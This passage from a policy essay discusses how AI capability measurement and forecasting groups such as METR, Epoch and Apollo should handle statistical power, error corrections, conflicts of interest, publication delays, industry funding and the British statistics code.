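With seven models, Costa's comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the scales only if the difference was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. At roughly 1,000 runs per model, one change of tasks would require about 31,000 runs. A group could use fewer models if it chose them from across the whole range of old scores, but it would need continued access to them, and developers withdraw old models.

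Correcting errors takes less work, though a group that both measures and forecasts needs two policies. The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Voluntary Application of the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) separates three meanings of "error". The Commission, Scotland's independent budget forecaster, uses "forecast error" for the gap between a forecast and the actual result, "modelling error" for a model that doesn't work as expected, and "publication error" for a published figure that isn't the one it intended. Its formal corrections process now covers only publication errors. When it reissues a document, it adds a version log and publishes a list of the changes.

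The commission dropped modelling errors from this process because its members adjust the models' output by judgement, so nobody can say what they would have forecast without the error. That is reasonable for forecasts but would be a bad rule for measurements. METR's curve-fitting mistake was a modelling error whose effect METR could calculate exactly by running the corrected software. The British code has a better rule for measurements, under which a producer should correct errors as soon as possible and be clear about the nature and scale of the change.

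A group can give everyone equal access to its data and still sell its expertise. The British code requires free and equal access to published statistics, but allows producers to charge for supplementary services if they publish their pricing policy. An AI trend group could sell an investment firm a day of its analysts' time, as long as they use only data that is already public. The code also requires producers to keep a list of everyone who sees a figure before it is final. For an AI group, that list would often include the developer of the model being measured.

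Limits on staff trading are easy to write but may make hiring harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Recusing a shareholder from one company's evaluation works if the evaluation affects only that company, but it works less well for a ranking, because a high score for one developer is bad for its rivals' shareholders. A trend group should therefore ban its staff from owning shares in AI companies and from betting on any series the group measures or forecasts. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the group could give new staff a deadline and keep them away from unpublished results until they have sold.

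### A result for an unreleased model

Suppose 15 of the group's 40 people build and run tests, five make forecasts, and the rest do engineering, administration and other research. The forecasters publish a dated forecast on the first of every month. The latest forecast is that the best model at the end of the quarter will have a time horizon of 20 hours, with an 80% range of 14 to 28. A developer then lends the group an unreleased model, on condition that the group publishes nothing until the model goes on sale.

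| Day | Step | Who knows the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six evaluators begin testing the model under a codename. | Nobody |
| 8 | The tests finish and give a horizon of 30 hours. | The six evaluators |
| 8–10 | The evaluators run a fixed list of checks, and the head of measurement signs off the figure and its error range. | Seven people |
| 10 | The group freezes the latest monthly forecast as the one it will score. | The same seven |
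| 11–15 | The developer checks the text for confidential material. | The seven and the developer |
| 24 | The model goes on sale. At a set hour, the group publishes the result beside the frozen forecast. | Everyone |
| 31 | The forecasters publish an update, which the head of forecasting signs off. | Everyone |

The conflict of interest could do the most damage during the checks. Suppose the evaluators find two doubtful tasks, and dropping them would lower the figure to 27 hours, just inside the forecast's range. The head of measurement uses written criteria to decide whether the tasks are broken, and if they are, the group removes them from every model's score. The rules can't prevent the evaluators from knowing what their colleagues predicted, since the forecast is public, but they ensure that nobody with a forecast to defend decides which tasks count.

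The forecasters publish every month, whether or not a test is under way, because a special request to freeze a forecast would tell them that a result was coming. The frozen forecast should also leave nothing to argue about afterwards. Costa lists six things that a defensible forecast should report:

- exactly what it predicts;
- the version of the benchmark, and how that version relates to earlier ones;
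- the model, software and computing budget behind each score;
- the data that support the trend, and what is missing from them;
- how far the sources depend on one another; and
- a fixed plan for scoring the forecast, even if the measure changes.

In this case the scoring plan might count a result outside the 80% range as a miss. The group would then publish a miss on day 24 if the new model was still the best at the end of the quarter. The group can't score the forecast until then, but readers would already see that it looked too low.

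The head of measurement also needs to be able to decline to sign off on any number. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. If the tests reveal a serious danger, such as an AI helping someone build a weapon, the evaluators should warn the developer and the relevant authorities immediately, regardless of the rules on forecasts and publicity, and record that they did so.

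### What a delay costs

While a finished result waits, the best models keep improving. If capability doubles every *D* days, then over a delay of *d* days it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(*d*/*D*).

| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 5% |
| 28 days | 17% | 10% |
| One year | 700% | 228% |

In the example, the result waits 14 days between sign-off and publication. If time horizons double every four months, a 30-hour horizon falls about two and a half hours behind the trend during that wait. That is small compared with METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.5, which spanned more than 18 hours. The second row is the four weeks' notice required, where possible, before a release under the British code. That would be tolerable for a quarterly report but annoying for results on a newly launched model.

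The last row supports a warning in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The report recommends tracking several indicators in real time. A group with a firewall can still follow this advice, because it can publish every week even if each figure is two weeks old.

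The formula covers only steady growth. In the example, the forecasters expected 20 hours and the result was 30, so their public estimate for the best models was a third too low until day 24, a much larger error than the 8% from being out of date. But most of that wait came from the developer's condition, which the group would have faced without any firewall. The rules themselves added the week between publication and the forecast update, which makes the estimate about 4% too low if the doubling time is four months.

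### Scarce experts and irregular launches

Few people understand both the tests and the forecasts, so a small group can't practically limit each of them to one job all year. It can instead separate the two roles for each decision. A researcher could help design a benchmark in spring and forecast a different one in autumn, but could never approve a result that would score their own forecast. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, similarly calls a blanket exclusion of people with past ties to developers impractical and undesirable, and notes that rotating evaluators reduces continuity. One drawback of letting people switch roles is that a designer who later forecasts will remember which tasks are likely to raise the score. That knowledge can improve the forecast, and does little harm if someone else controls the tasks.

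Model launches follow no calendar, so a group can't announce next year's publication dates in January, but it can announce a rule, such as publishing at 3 pm on the tenth working day after a model goes on sale. If it needs longer, it should say so by that deadline and explain why. The British code covers ad hoc releases as well as regular ones, and it lets producers change an announced date if the chief statistician agrees and they promptly explain the reason. A fixed interval would also let outsiders notice if METR took longer over a surprising result.

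Developers publish their own scores on launch day, and an independent figure that comes ten days later will get less attention. The group could limit this loss by announcing on launch day when its own result will appear. Early access would let it publish on launch day, but it would then need the developer's goodwill for every model. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If readers trust the group to publish ten days later, it can buy access like any other customer. The case for waiting is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a correct result may come too late if millions of people are already using the model.

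Forecasters also have good reasons to influence what the group measures because, as Zheng Jingping pointed out, they notice which data are missing. The Scottish Fiscal Commission publishes a "Statement of Data Needs" every two years, listing the data that would improve its forecasts. An AI group's forecasters could do the same every few months. They might, for example, ask for more tasks longer than 40 hours and explain which disagreement those tasks would settle. The head of measurement would then choose the tasks and set the scoring rules before anyone had results, so that forecasters couldn't adjust the results.

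### Whether evaluators should charge AI companies

Apollo Research generally asks AI companies to pay a fair market price for its evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that AI evaluation should be modeled on larger, well-established industries, and that evaluators deserve fair pay until better mechanisms exist. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company does not take part in evaluating it.

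There is a good case for evaluators charging AI companies for their work. When an evaluator works for free, charitable donors cover a cost of doing business for very rich companies. Fees from several clients can also reduce a group's dependence on one donor, such as Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving. And outsiders can judge a contract at a market price more easily than a friendly exchange of free tokens and access.

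But a ban on result-dependent fees covers only the current contract. A company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and the evaluator knows this. If a 40-person group got 30% of its income from one company, losing that company could mean cutting about 12 jobs, compared with four if the share were 10%. A group that refuses company money, as METR does, can still lose access to a company's models, but it wouldn't lose income.

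Most proposals for outside assessment would limit payment without banning it. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts for-profit auditors but would restrict the other services they sell to the companies they audit. It adds that AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating advanced AI, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and says that evaluators should avoid "significant commercial ties" with the developers they assess. Whether Apollo's prices count as significant would depend on how much of its income comes from each client.

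Whether a trend group accepts a company's money should depend on what the company is buying. Payment for an occasional commissioned report on one model is acceptable, with a low cap on each client's share of income, because readers know who paid and can discount the report accordingly. Company money is not acceptable for a series that compares rival companies, because forecasters use the series for years without looking at the contracts behind it, and every company that pays for it is also ranked in it.

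The companies could instead pay jointly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help set up. A shared fund would stop a company from punishing its own evaluator by withdrawing a fee. But the companies would still share some interests, such as persuading investors that progress will continue, so someone outside the industry would have to choose the evaluators.

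Complete separation is rare even in government. As recently as 2026, the Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* argued for setting the OBR's budget separately from the Treasury's. A private group can't set up a tax-funded trust like the one Georgiou proposed, but it can ask donors to commit money several years ahead and to state in writing that results won't affect renewal.

### Adopting the British statistics code

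An AI group could adopt some of these rules through an existing scheme. The Office for Statistics Regulation runs it for organizations that produce data or analysis outside official statistics and choose to follow the principles of its code. As the regulator's *A Commitment to Trustworthiness, Quality and Value (TQV)* explains, an organization compares its practices with the code's ten principles and publishes a statement of how it meets them, ideally saying which parts it doesn't apply. The regulator then adds the organization to a public register and asks it once a year to confirm that it still applies the principles.

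The scheme had more than 35 producers, according to an abstract for the ISI World Statistics Congress. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Register of TQV Voluntary Application* includes the polling company Ipsos, violence researchers at Cardiff University and the service that handles British university applications. The scheme is open to any producer, but nearly all its members are British and none is an AI trend group.

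The Scottish Fiscal Commission is the closest precedent, because it makes forecasts and has applied the code to its whole organization. In *Producing quality, trustworthy and valuable information?*, Spowage describes how, as deputy chief executive, she trained new staff in the code's principles before the commission made any public commitment. The commission then began sending out a monthly notice of forthcoming publications, with exact dates at least six weeks ahead, wrote a corrections policy and published a spreadsheet of every table and chart. She called these "simple measures", but they would be harder for most AI groups, because the commission was new and had hired people who already knew the code from government. The commission also forecasts figures that mostly come from other bodies, so its experience offers little evidence about combining data production with forecasting.

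The scheme provides only weak outside review. When the scheme began, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2018) said it would not proactively regulate voluntary members or assess their compliance. It still has no formal role in regulating them. If someone complains about a member's figures, the regulator contacts the member, looks at its statement and procedures, and gives informal advice. It may also comment in public.

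Even so, joining would give critics a specific promise to hold the group to. METR's first notice of its March 2026 correction omitted the size of the error. If METR had committed to the code's rule on corrections, a reader could have cited the breach and asked the regulator to look at it. General principles such as "be transparent" would have been less useful, so a group that joins should promise specific practices.

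The commission relies on an outside body for an actual inspection. The OECD (2025) reviewed its performance and included a table showing how it had implemented the recommendations of a 2019 review. An AI group could invite a few official statisticians and testing experts every three years, let them examine its secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish their report unedited. The follow-up table is also worth copying because it makes ignored recommendations easy to spot.

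Reviewers can find faults in a method, but only another measurement can show how much the method affects the results. Costa found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in his audit (73%) came from METR's current time horizon series. He chose the records for a study that needed METR's data, so METR's share of all AI measurement is surely lower. Forecasters who rely on that series still face a risk, because all 52 results come from one set of tasks and can all contain the same error. Having a second group test the same models on its own long tasks would reveal errors that a code of practice could not.

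### Proposals for public AI statistics

A government could pay for that second set of measurements. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments systematically measure AI's capabilities and effects, because they lacked the information to make policy. Several governments now have institutes that test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) connects the institutes of nine countries and the EU. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and changed its name to reflect a new emphasis on measurement, but its purpose is to develop shared methods rather than publish a regular series of measurements. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that America's national standards agency had started a programme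 to evaluate models independently on blind test data. Blind data would avoid the problem Epoch had when OpenAI owned the questions.

The fullest proposal is in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which calls for publicly funded institutes that the law would protect from the companies they evaluate. It also wants a "benchmark observatory" to track scores, contamination and who controls each benchmark. Its economic model treats a benchmark's validity, or how much a score reveals about a system's real ability, as something that wears out:

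validity next year = (1 − δ) × validity this year + renewal.

Here δ is the share of validity lost each year. It rises as models improve and developers learn the questions. Renewal rises with money, expert labour and public accountability. For example, if validity starts at 100, δ is 40% and renewal adds 20, next year's validity is 80. If publishing the live questions raised δ to 60%, validity would fall to 60. If the institute instead kept the questions secret and published its procedures, δ would stay at 40%. If the extra accountability also raised renewal to 30, validity would be 90.

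The model assumes that secrecy and accountability have these effects but doesn't estimate their size, so an institute can't use it to decide how much to hide. It does suggest how to adapt the openness of official statistics to AI. A group should publish how it writes, checks and retires questions, who governs the benchmark and how it tests for contamination, but keep its current questions secret.

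Most proposals involving statistical offices concern AI's effects on the economy rather than its abilities. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks the main American statistical agencies to study those effects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes a letter from nine senators seeking better data on jobs, after Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track jobs that AI creates and destroys. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a task force to coordinate the agencies and an index of AI use by industry and region that would combine surveys with data from AI providers. Forecasters could check their predictions against these figures, which no AI group would control, but only for questions about AI's use and economic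 impact.

*Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025) proposed a British "Office for Superintelligence" modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, it would advise public bodies and audit how well the government had prepared for AI. It would be independent like the OBR, but it wouldn't make forecasts, which is the OBR's main job, or measure AI systems.

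Very little of this work deals with separating the people who measure AI from those who forecast it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, which would include AI companies. They also want outsiders to test influential models and compare predictions with outcomes. But they name Epoch and METR among the groups that should expand, without asking them to separate measurement from forecasting. Costa's fixed scoring plans come closest to such a separation, but they are one researcher's proposal for what a forecast should report, not rules for running an organization.

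A public institute would need such rules as well. The legal protection in *The Benchmark Ceiling* is against the companies being evaluated, but a government that has promised voters a successful AI industry, or spent heavily on one, would also care about the scores. A president can dismiss the head of a public measuring body over disappointing figures, as happened to Erika McEntarfer at the Bureau of Labor Statistics.
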